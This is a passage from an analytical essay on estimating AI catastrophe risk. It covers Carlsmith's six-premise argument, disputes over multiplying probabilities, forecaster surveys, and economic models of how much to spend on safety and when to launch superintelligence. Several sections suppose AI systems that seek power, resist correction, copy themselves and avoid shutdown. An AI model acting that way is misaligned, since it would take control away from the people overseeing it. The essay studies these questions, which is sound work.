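If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and r is 0.8, effective compute grows by almost two orders of magnitude a year, or nearly six in three years, without a software intelligence explosion. The assumed hardware growth is slower than the 3.3-fold a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI computing capacity. If r is 0.6, effective compute grows about as fast as Crox estimates it has in recent years, so automation would maintain the recent pace but not permanently raise it. The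 conclusion that AI improves much faster than it does now can therefore hold even if r is slightly below the critical value, as long as hardware keeps growing quickly.

Growth in hardware may depend on AI. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop like GATE's, in which income from more capable AI pays for more chips, and also for more data. If that loop is strong enough, progress can accelerate without any automation of research. But it is slower than a loop that runs only through software, and it can be interrupted. For example, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

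The AI Futures Model also depends on this growth in computing power. With one set of inputs, the step from an Automated Coder to superintelligence takes 2.7 years. If the Automated Coder does not arrive until about 2040, the same step takes just over four years, probably because computing power in the model is growing more slowly by then.

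## The probability of AI catastrophe as a product of uncertain steps

Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a separate question from when it will overtake human researchers. The best-known calculation of that risk is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which divides one route to existential catastrophe into six steps and multiplies their probabilities to get about 5% by 2070. Joseph Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be. He also produced the estimate of the brain's computing power behind the biological anchors.

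### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand how gaining power over people would help those plans. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended could have a reason to seek power and resist correction. Each probability in the table assumes the earlier premises are true.

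| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
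| This grows until almost all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the result the most. For the third premise, Carlsmith thought that training heavily against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that testing would expose many problems before deployment. For the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than losing control of the world.

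He would have added a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without satisfying every premise. The total leaves out deliberate misuse of AI. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the individual steps.

### How errors in the steps compound

The next table shows the product when every step has the same probability.

| Probability of each step | Three steps | Six steps | Ten steps |
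|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |

If one person gives each of six steps an 80% chance and another gives each a 95% chance, they may think they roughly agree, but their overall probabilities differ almost threefold. Raising the probability of each step from 50% to 95% less than doubles it, but multiplies the overall probability by 47.

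Carlsmith's estimate is similarly sensitive to errors in its six probabilities. If all six are ten percentage points too high, the risk is 1.6%. If they are all ten points too low (five for the last, which cannot exceed 100%), it is 12.7%. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

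Because no probability can exceed 100%, correcting one step can lower the total by a much larger factor than it can raise it. Making either of the 40% premises certain would raise Carlsmith's total only to 13%, whereas reducing a single premise to one in a thousand would lower the total to about one in ten thousand. This asymmetry affects how large an error can be, but it gives no reason to think that an estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

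The risk by 2070 would still be at least 1% if the overall estimate were five times too high, but not if it were ten times too high. Halving the probabilities of any two steps lowers the estimate to 1.3%, and halving a third lowers it to 0.6%. The conclusion that catastrophe is less likely than not is harder to overturn, because the six probabilities would have to average about 89% for their product to reach one half.

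### Treating each step as a distribution

Carlsmith calculated his headline figure by multiplying single numbers, one for each step. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates, a health economist who posts on the EA Forum as Froolow, examined what happens if each number is uncertain. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities that discuss AI risk. The survey assumed that AGI would be invented and asked about six steps similar to Carlsmith's. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%, and the average answer to a direct question about the risk was 23.2%.

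Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked a respondent at random, separately for each question, and multiplied the chosen answers. The median risk was just under 3%. About one in twenty forecasts gave a risk of at least 50%, which helped raise the mean to about 9.6%. The geometric mean of the odds gave a risk of 1.6%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where this risk is low.

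The median falls because high answers on some steps cannot make up for a low answer on another. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% would not raise that product. But if the steps are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so spreading out the answers for each step around the same mean lowers the median product without changing the mean product. The mean of 9.6% is below the original 18.7% mainly because Bates had averaged the answers to each question as odds, which gives more weight to answers near 0% or 100%.

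For a decision about a single event, the mean is the right figure. Suppose you win a bet if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair and the other has a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and you should bet as if it were 25%. If you used the geometric mean of the odds, you would get about 9% and refuse good bets. The spread still matters because, as Bates emphasises, if the risk may be either tiny or enormous, finding out which is very valuable.

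Mixing different people's answers also removes any correlation between the steps. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Picking one of the two answers at random for each step gives an average of only 2.6%. When Bates kept each respondent's answers together, the mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%. Keeping them together makes sense if optimism about several steps has a common cause, such as a belief that governments and companies will handle AI competently. If the optimism only reflects the person's mood, mixing may be better.

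Bates later changed the structure of the model without changing the average probability of each step. Carlsmith's chain fixes the order of events, but in reality someone might find a way to make AI safe before a catastrophe happens. The survey's median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and its median date for solving the safety problem was 2060, which is just too late. But when Bates drew the dates at random thousands of times, the solution came first in some runs, and the estimated risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%.

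Part of that fall is not reassuring, because it comes from runs in which a different disaster, such as a nuclear war, happened before AI could cause one. The model also assumes that a single discovery would remove the risk completely. A reduction of a third is small compared with the other uncertainties here, but it came from questioning one assumption that reviewers of Carlsmith's report had mostly left unchallenged while debating his probabilities.

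### Whether splitting an argument biases the answer

Yudkowsky calls this way of estimating probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave him a 50% chance of passing each stage, and so about a 2% chance of passing them all. Once Trump had passed four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave 74%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

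Yudkowsky argues that people can underestimate how likely an outcome is when they multiply the probabilities of its stages. When they imagine that the early stages have succeeded, they don't revise their view of the later ones enough, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also tend to give each stage a moderate probability, so a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding stages.

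Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applies this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He points out that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the method.

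Carlsmith had tried to guard against this with a three-step version, whose probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20% also multiply to about 5%. If using more steps had lowered his estimate, the shorter version should have given a higher one. The match is only modest evidence that it hadn't, because he already knew the longer version's result and was used to thinking in its terms.

He also replied that some conclusions do require several things to be true. His example is a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Someone who estimated its probability in one step would be more likely to get it wrong. In his view, the skill is to divide an argument at its real uncertainties and to identify any common cause that would make several steps more likely together. He agreed that a very fast takeoff might be such a cause.

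Soares estimated the probability with both versions of the argument, getting 77% with three steps and 69% with six. Splitting the argument lowered his answer by about a tenth, while the two men's three-step answers differ by a factor of about 15. Most of their disagreement must therefore be about AI itself. Soares expected AI sooner, thought it much harder to make safe, and doubted that a trillion-dollar accident would prompt an adequate response, because Covid had not led governments to ban dangerous research on viruses.

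Soares's preferred remedy is to write survival as a chain too. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that people might well survive without meeting all three conditions. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that lists of alternatives can mislead as easily as chains. Ten independent routes to disaster at 5% each give a total probability of about 40%, so slightly overestimating the probability of each route produces an alarming figure.

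The dispute has recurred over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and estimated a 2.6% risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend. The estimate multiplies five probabilities:

- 90% that people ever build superintelligence
- 30% that ordinary training fails to make it safe
- 30% that better methods fail too
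- 40% that no near-disaster leads people to shut it down
- 80% that it is able to overpower humanity

*Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a response by a MIRI researcher, argues that conditioning each step on the earlier ones is harder than promising to do so. If ordinary training fails because the problem is hard, better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the probability that they fail from 30% to 60% would double the total to 5.2%. The five steps also leave out people using AI to commit atrocities, which the blogger considers more likely, at 8%.

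The response also shows that dividing an estimate into stages can make disaster look too likely. Someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years implies a 63% chance of destruction over the century, but may have no considered opinion about the risk in a particular year such as 2093.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can still be valid. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, one participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that its best forecasters did this all the time. The method works if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened and if other routes to the outcome are unlikely. For AI, whether these conditions hold is a matter of judgment, and different judgments can easily change the answer severalfold.

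### How far forecasters disagree

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. The superforecasters' figure was low partly because they thought transformative AI was very unlikely to arrive even by 2070.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the same organisers' later study, in which a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about the danger looked for questions that might change their minds. The concerned participants gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither side changed its estimate much. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators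 would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned participants put it at 40%. So their disagreement about this century is largely about how soon and how suddenly severe harm might come.

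Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When researchers were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%, although this narrower event cannot be more likely. Different researchers answered the two versions of the question, but a twofold change from wording alone suggests that many of them had no precise probability in mind.

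| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Bentham's Bulldog | Extinction or loss of control from misaligned AI, at any time | 2.6% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 5% |
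| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power | 5% |
| Concerned group, Forecasting Research Institute | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| Soares | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | 77% |

The highest figure is about 640 times the lowest. The events differ, but not by enough to explain such a range. Estimates from people who use the same premises can be much closer. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later raised to about 4%. This agreement may reflect the similar views of people in the field more than the accuracy of the result.

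Most of these forecasters put the risk above 1%, but the superforecasters, who have the best record on ordinary questions, do not. They have done less well on AI, where they badly underestimated spending on training runs. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, so past accuracy can't settle which group to believe.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues' point about flawed safety studies also applies to chains of premises. Suppose a sceptic gives 10% to each of Carlsmith's six premises and gets a risk of one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that this chain misdescribes the danger, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the sceptic's figure.

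That is a good reason to distrust a calculation that puts the risk from AI at one in a million. But it doesn't show that the risk is 0.5%, because the 10% was an assumption. If the risk when the chain is wrong were one in ten thousand, the total would be only six in a million. Anyone who uses the argument as evidence of danger needs separate reasons to think AI would be dangerous if the sceptic's reasoning failed.

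Cosmic rays provide some independent evidence about that remaining risk for particle accelerators, since they have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. A second, independent argument for safety also reduces the effect of a flaw in the first. If each has a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in ten thousand. Nothing in history resembles the arrival of machines more capable than people, so neither sceptics about AI risk nor those who fear AI can use past frequencies to support their view of the remaining risk.

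The correction also matters much less for the probabilities that forecasters give. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's framework is wrong, and the risk in that case is between 1% and 20%, his original 5% becomes 3.8% to 9.5%. Soares's 77% becomes 55% if there is the same 30% chance that his framework is wrong and the risk in that case is 5%. Even the sceptics' 0.12% may need no correction, because it is a judgment about the whole question, and a careful forecaster would already have allowed for being mistaken.

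### Arguments that need only a small probability

*A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* avoids the dispute about exact figures by relying on just two premises. The first is that AI is likely to change life on Earth more in a short time than anything since our species began. The second is that people find it hard to steer rapid change when powerful groups have conflicting interests and the technology is new. It follows that the change could turn out very badly for people. The argument contains no numerical probability, so no error in a number can overturn it. But it can't help anyone distinguish a risk of one in ten from one in ten million.

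The philosopher Richard Chappell sees no barrier in principle to artificial superintelligence and thinks reasonable uncertainty requires at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. He argues that if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop, within a decade, a technology we can't be confident humanity would survive, the danger is credible enough to deserve urgent investigation and investment in precautions. How much to spend at a given probability has to be calculated separately.

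Chappell's 1% is the probability that superintelligence arrives, and the probability of catastrophe can be much lower. Someone who gives superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving and humanity a 95% chance of surviving it puts the risk at 0.05%, or one in two thousand. That is less than half of the sceptics' 0.12%, so a person can accept Chappell's argument and still think most estimates in the table are far too high.

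One critic replied that the starting probability for any particular decade should be well below 1%, and that current language models lack abilities that general intelligence would need. He compared today's excitement with that of the 1840s, when Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer led one admirer to imagine machines carrying out "conceptions of intelligence". The first general-purpose electronic computer came a century later. Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely to arrive in a decade of extraordinary progress than in an arbitrary one. He said that observers in the 1840s could reasonably have given rapid progress a small chance while being 99% sure that they would soon meet an obstacle.

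In a rough calculation, another participant in the exchange started from a 25% chance of AGI over the next century, spread it evenly to get 2.5% per decade, and divided that by five to be cautious, leaving 0.5%. They still thought 0.5% was worth worrying about, but it is below Chappell's threshold, so the argument can fail with such cautious inputs.

By late 2026 the premise about the arrival of superintelligence was much more secure. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and even if that is a tenfold overestimate, the probability is still several per cent. That milestone falls short of superintelligence, but the premise allows a decade rather than a single year. The premise about survival is now the weaker one, because one reader might take "can't be confident" to mean a 20% chance of disaster and another might take it to mean 0.1%.

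The critic also denied that a probability above 1% would make AI safety a good use of money. He said that companies, universities and governments already work on it, and that nobody can study the safety of a technology that does not yet exist. The first point concerns how much good additional money would do, which Chappell's threshold doesn't account for. The second has become less convincing because developers are building systems that increasingly do AI research themselves, and researchers can test those systems now.

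A more general objection to the phrase "at least 1%" is that an initially unlikely claim with little evidence behind it may deserve a much lower probability. Defenders of an implausible claim can often say that it surely deserves some small probability, which leaves the critic to explain why it doesn't. This defense is especially weak when an argument needs several such claims. If three claims each have a 1% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all three are true is one in a million.

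## Cost-benefit arguments that count only people alive today

Someone who has settled on a probability of catastrophe still has to decide how much to pay to reduce it. Governments make similar decisions about dangerous roads and polluted air using the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

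To put a dollar value on preventing a death, economists use surveys or behaviour, such as what people pay for smoke alarms and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

### A programme that costs $10 billion

At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. A programme that costs $10 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers everyone's risk of death by about 3 in a million. An estimated reduction of 1 in 1,000 would be worth $3.3 trillion, or 330 times the cost. The programme would still be worth funding if that estimate were 100 times too high, but not if it were 1,000 times too high. If it were a million times too high, the benefit would be only $3.3 million.

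The size of the risk limits how much good the programme can do. If the risk is 5%, as Carlsmith originally estimated, the programme has to remove 1/16,500 of it to break even. If the risk is 0.12%, as the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study estimated, the programme has to remove 1/400 of it. If the risk were only one in a million, removing all of it would not be worth $10 billion.

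The method works only for small changes in risk. The total of $3,300 trillion is more than a hundred times what the United States produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Evaluating a plan to spend several per cent of national income requires a model in which each remaining dollar becomes more valuable to people as they give up more money.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

The economist Charles Jones built a model of this kind in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP (a country's yearly output) in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than American GDP per person (about $85,000).

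In the model, a typical person gives up a share x of income every year for T years. AI then either kills everyone or does not, and the probability that it does is

δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^(T·x)]

The initial risk, δ₀, is 1%. Spending could remove at most half of that risk (φ = 0.5), and spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part (ξ = 0.5). T is ten years, and future generations are given no weight.

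With these values, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one input at a time.

| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
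| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Value of a statistical life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| Twenty years until the danger arrives | 10.2% |

All these results are above 5%, but no input changes by more than a factor of two and a half. Jones calculates that the best share of GDP to spend falls to zero if either φ or ξ is five times lower, or if the initial risk is 0.1%. Solving the model's equation for other values gives a best share of 1% at an initial risk of 0.26%, and zero at 0.24%. The conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile therefore doesn't survive a tenfold overestimate of any of these three inputs.

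Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random inputs. The average share was 8.1% of GDP, but a third of the runs gave zero. The initial risk was equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 2%, so only one run in twenty had a risk below 0.1%. When he raised the upper limit to 10%, the average share rose to 20.7%, and 13% of runs still gave zero.

The model's units also appear to be mismatched. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost the average American about $134,000. It would lower that person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. This is still the model's recommended level of spending because its equation compares the full value of a person's remaining life with only one year of the ten-year sacrifice.

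Counting all ten years has the same effect as dividing the initial risk by ten. The best share of GDP to spend on safety is then zero at the baseline risk of 1% and becomes positive only above about 2.4%. It is 8.3% at a risk of 5%, the median estimate among AI researchers in 2023, and 15.8% at 10%. Spending on this scale is therefore justified only if the risk is higher than Jones's baseline or safety measures achieve more per dollar.

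### The ordinary rules of government

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assume that safety measures achieve much more. They argue that the US government's existing rules for cost-benefit analysis justify far more spending on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply about a 1.85% chance per decade of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people.

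They propose a set of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume that it would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation then has three steps:

- Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population, so the measures would save about 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, this is worth $1.27 trillion.
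- If the whole benefit comes after ten years and officials discount it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the years of life saved would belong to Americans alive now, and their share of the benefit, $517 billion, is still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley consider these assumptions too cautious and think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is about 20 times the cost. The case then survives a tenfold overestimate of the risk reduction but not a hundredfold one. In the cautious version, it fails if the risk reduction is only half the assumed figure.

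They support the 0.1 points with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that resemble ours in every known respect, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in a thousand. This restates the estimate without adding evidence for it. A better argument is that 0.1 points is only about a twentieth of their estimate of the decade's risk, which seems a modest achievement for $400 billion.

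Most of that money would go to pandemic protection, including vaccines, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring. The case for this spending doesn't depend on forecasts of unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so reducing the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost.

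AI has no comparable record, and the plan allots at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. Under the cautious assumptions, that spending breaks even if it lowers the decade's AI risk by about 15 in a million, which is about 1/700 of the risk implied by Ord's estimate. If the sceptics' 0.12% is right and spread evenly up to 2100, the spending has to remove about a tenth of the decade's AI risk to break even.

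### How much risk a dollar removes

Estimates of the value of a statistical life differ by a factor of two or three, which matters little here. Assumptions about how much risk a dollar removes differ far more. The table shows how much $10 billion would reduce risk under each assumption, using the effect of the first $10 billion for Jones and the average effect per $10 billion for Shulman and Thornley. The last column compares this with the risk reduction of 3 in a million needed to break even at $10 million a life, without discounting.

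| Assumption | Cut in risk per $10 billion | Multiple of break-even |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, baseline | 1.2 in a million | 0.4 |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | 25 in a million | 8 |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 125 in a million | 41 |
| The example above | 1,000 in a million | 330 |

None of these figures comes from a measurement, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the effect of past spending on the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. Researchers can test whether a safety technique makes a particular AI system behave better, but they would still have to guess how much that lowers the chance of disaster.

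Jones could be roughly right, and so could Shulman and Thornley, because the first few billion dollars presumably buy the best opportunities. But in Jones's formula, returns diminish very slowly. After Americans have spent a year's GDP, about $28 trillion, the next dollar still removes half as much risk as the first. A model with this shape can help assess spending of several per cent of GDP, but a result of zero is weak evidence against a programme a thousand times smaller.

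Small programmes can also be justified by a much smaller reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in grants for AI safety research from the National Science Foundation. If a life is valued at $10 million, these grants break even by lowering the risk by 6 in a billion. For someone who believes they lower it by one in a million, the case for them survives an error of two orders of magnitude.

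A large margin doesn't help if the policy makes things worse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a policy lowers the risk by some amount and a 40% chance that it raises it by the same amount. The expected reduction is a fifth of that amount, and if the two chances are reversed, the policy does harm on average however cheap it is. The direction can be uncertain for AI policy, since rules that drive development to less careful companies or countries could raise the risk.

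### Whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk

The calculations so far have assumed that someone will build advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks whether anyone should build it. In one version of the model, AI raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. The model gives the highest risk at which using the AI is still worthwhile.

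The answer depends on an exponent, γ (gamma), which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of an extra dollar by 2^γ, so the dollar is worth half as much if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3. The table's row for 1.5 is calculated from Jones's formula, and the other rows are his results.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
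|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 17% | 34% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Roughly doubling γ, from 1.01 to 2, reduces the acceptable risk from 35% to 5%, because when γ is above 1, consumption can improve life only up to a limit. Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about six times a year's consumption. If γ is 2, a year with unlimited consumption is worth only seven on the same scale, so people who already live well have little to gain and a great deal to lose.

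If γ is 1 or less, the limit disappears, and the model accepts any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that many economics papers use values above 1. But even above 1, a 5% risk is acceptable when γ is 1.5 and slightly too high when γ is 2, so the conclusion depends on differences far smaller than an order of magnitude.

A simpler version of the model, in which AI causes a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people use it to speed up growth, is just as sensitive to the risk. At a risk of 1% a year and a γ of 1, the best choice is to continue for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and has a one in three chance of killing everyone. At 2% a year, the best choice is never to start. The threshold for starting is about 1.7% a year, which is the 10% growth rate divided by the sixfold value of life.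 Jones chose both the 1% and 2% risks only for illustration.

### Longer lives

In the last column of the table, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The acceptable risk rises to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when it is 3. Longer lives compensate for the risk of death much better than money does, because their value doesn't shrink as people get richer. The choice of γ also matters much less, since going from 2 to 3 changes the acceptable risk by less than three percentage points.

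The argument then depends on whether AI would extend lives that much. The model also includes people born later, though it discounts their welfare, so the argument is not purely about people alive today. The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) adds this option, and after a 2025 correction to the post's code, a pause is the best choice for some input values.

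The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument about longer lives much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and compares launching superintelligence with surgery for a fatal disease. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once raises life expectancy if

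(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%. If life expectancy after a successful launch were only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is a break-even point for years of life. Bostrom then adds considerations that lower it, including discounting, which gives less weight to years in the distant future. If d₀ and d₁ are the yearly death rates before and after the launch and ρ is the discount rate, the break-even point becomes 1 − (d₁ + ρ)/(d₀ + ρ).

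| Life expectancy after success | Limit without discounting | Limit at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 140 years | 71% | 32% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 44% |
| No deaths at all | 100% | 45% |

Correcting a tenfold overestimate of future lifespans lowers the maximum acceptable risk from 97% to 71%. A 3% discount rate alone lowers it to 44%. The conclusion that a 20% risk is worth taking survives the tenfold error with or without discounting, but it assumes that the only alternative to launching now is never launching.

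### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting may be better. When people have 40 years left on average, about 2.5% die each year, so another year's delay helps them only if it cuts the risk by roughly 2.5 percentage points. The best delay follows the date-shift formula, with the speed of safety progress in place of the growth rate. If the risk halves every year, Bostrom calculates a best delay of about 7 months for an initial risk of 5% and 3.9 years for 50%. A tenfold error in the initial risk therefore changes the delay by just over three years.

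The recommended launch date is much less stable when safety improves slowly. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its value each year, the best choice without discounting is to launch immediately. With a discount rate of 3%, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching immediately is best again.

In his more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety improves fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He considers initial risks from 1% to 99% and eight possible schedules of safety progress, and the best pause at that stage is never longer than 6.3 years. This result is less robust than it looks, because the length of the pause depends largely on the assumed schedule. The longer pauses mostly end at 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, when he assumes safety progress slows down. His advice is "swift to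 harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the necessary ability quickly and then be ready to pause before using it widely. He also warns that a badly designed pause could move development into secret or military projects, or become permanent.

On the forum LessWrong, several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that its assumptions determine its conclusion. If only the lifespans of existing people matter, and only superintelligence can make them very long, it follows almost automatically that an enormous gamble is justified. One reader asked why the main analysis assigned no probability to ordinary biotechnology extending lives first. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, and his paper tests this case, but only as a variation. Another reader pointed out that AI could leave people in permanent servitude,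 which would be worse than death, the only failure the model includes.

Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than how long and how well they live. They also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that he does not endorse counting only existing people as a complete view of ethics. The reply about parents addresses only concern for relatives. Someone who would give up years of their own life so that humanity continues after them could reasonably reject a gamble that lengthens their life on average.

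## Expected-value arguments that count future generations

If future lives count as much as present ones, extinction is far worse than the deaths of everyone alive, because it also prevents all later lives. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* first estimates how many people could still live on Earth. If the planet can support a billion people at a time for another billion years, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives of about a century each. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives.

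Bostrom's larger estimate, 10⁵² lives, allows for space settlement and minds that run on computers. He gives this estimate a 1% chance of being right and calculates that reducing existential risk by 10⁻²⁰ would be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. Readers in the EA Forum thread *help me understand this expected value calculation* worked out that his inputs give 10³⁰. The published figure is too low by ten orders of magnitude, but correcting it does not change his conclusion that avoiding existential catastrophe should be a dominant concern for anyone who wants to benefit humanity as a whole.

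### How many lives the future might hold

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares spending on the far future with one of the best ways of saving lives now, using population scenarios from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold*.

| Scenario | Duration | Lives per century | Total lives |
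|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 million years | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, with digital minds | 1 million years | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10 billion years | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 1 billion years | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
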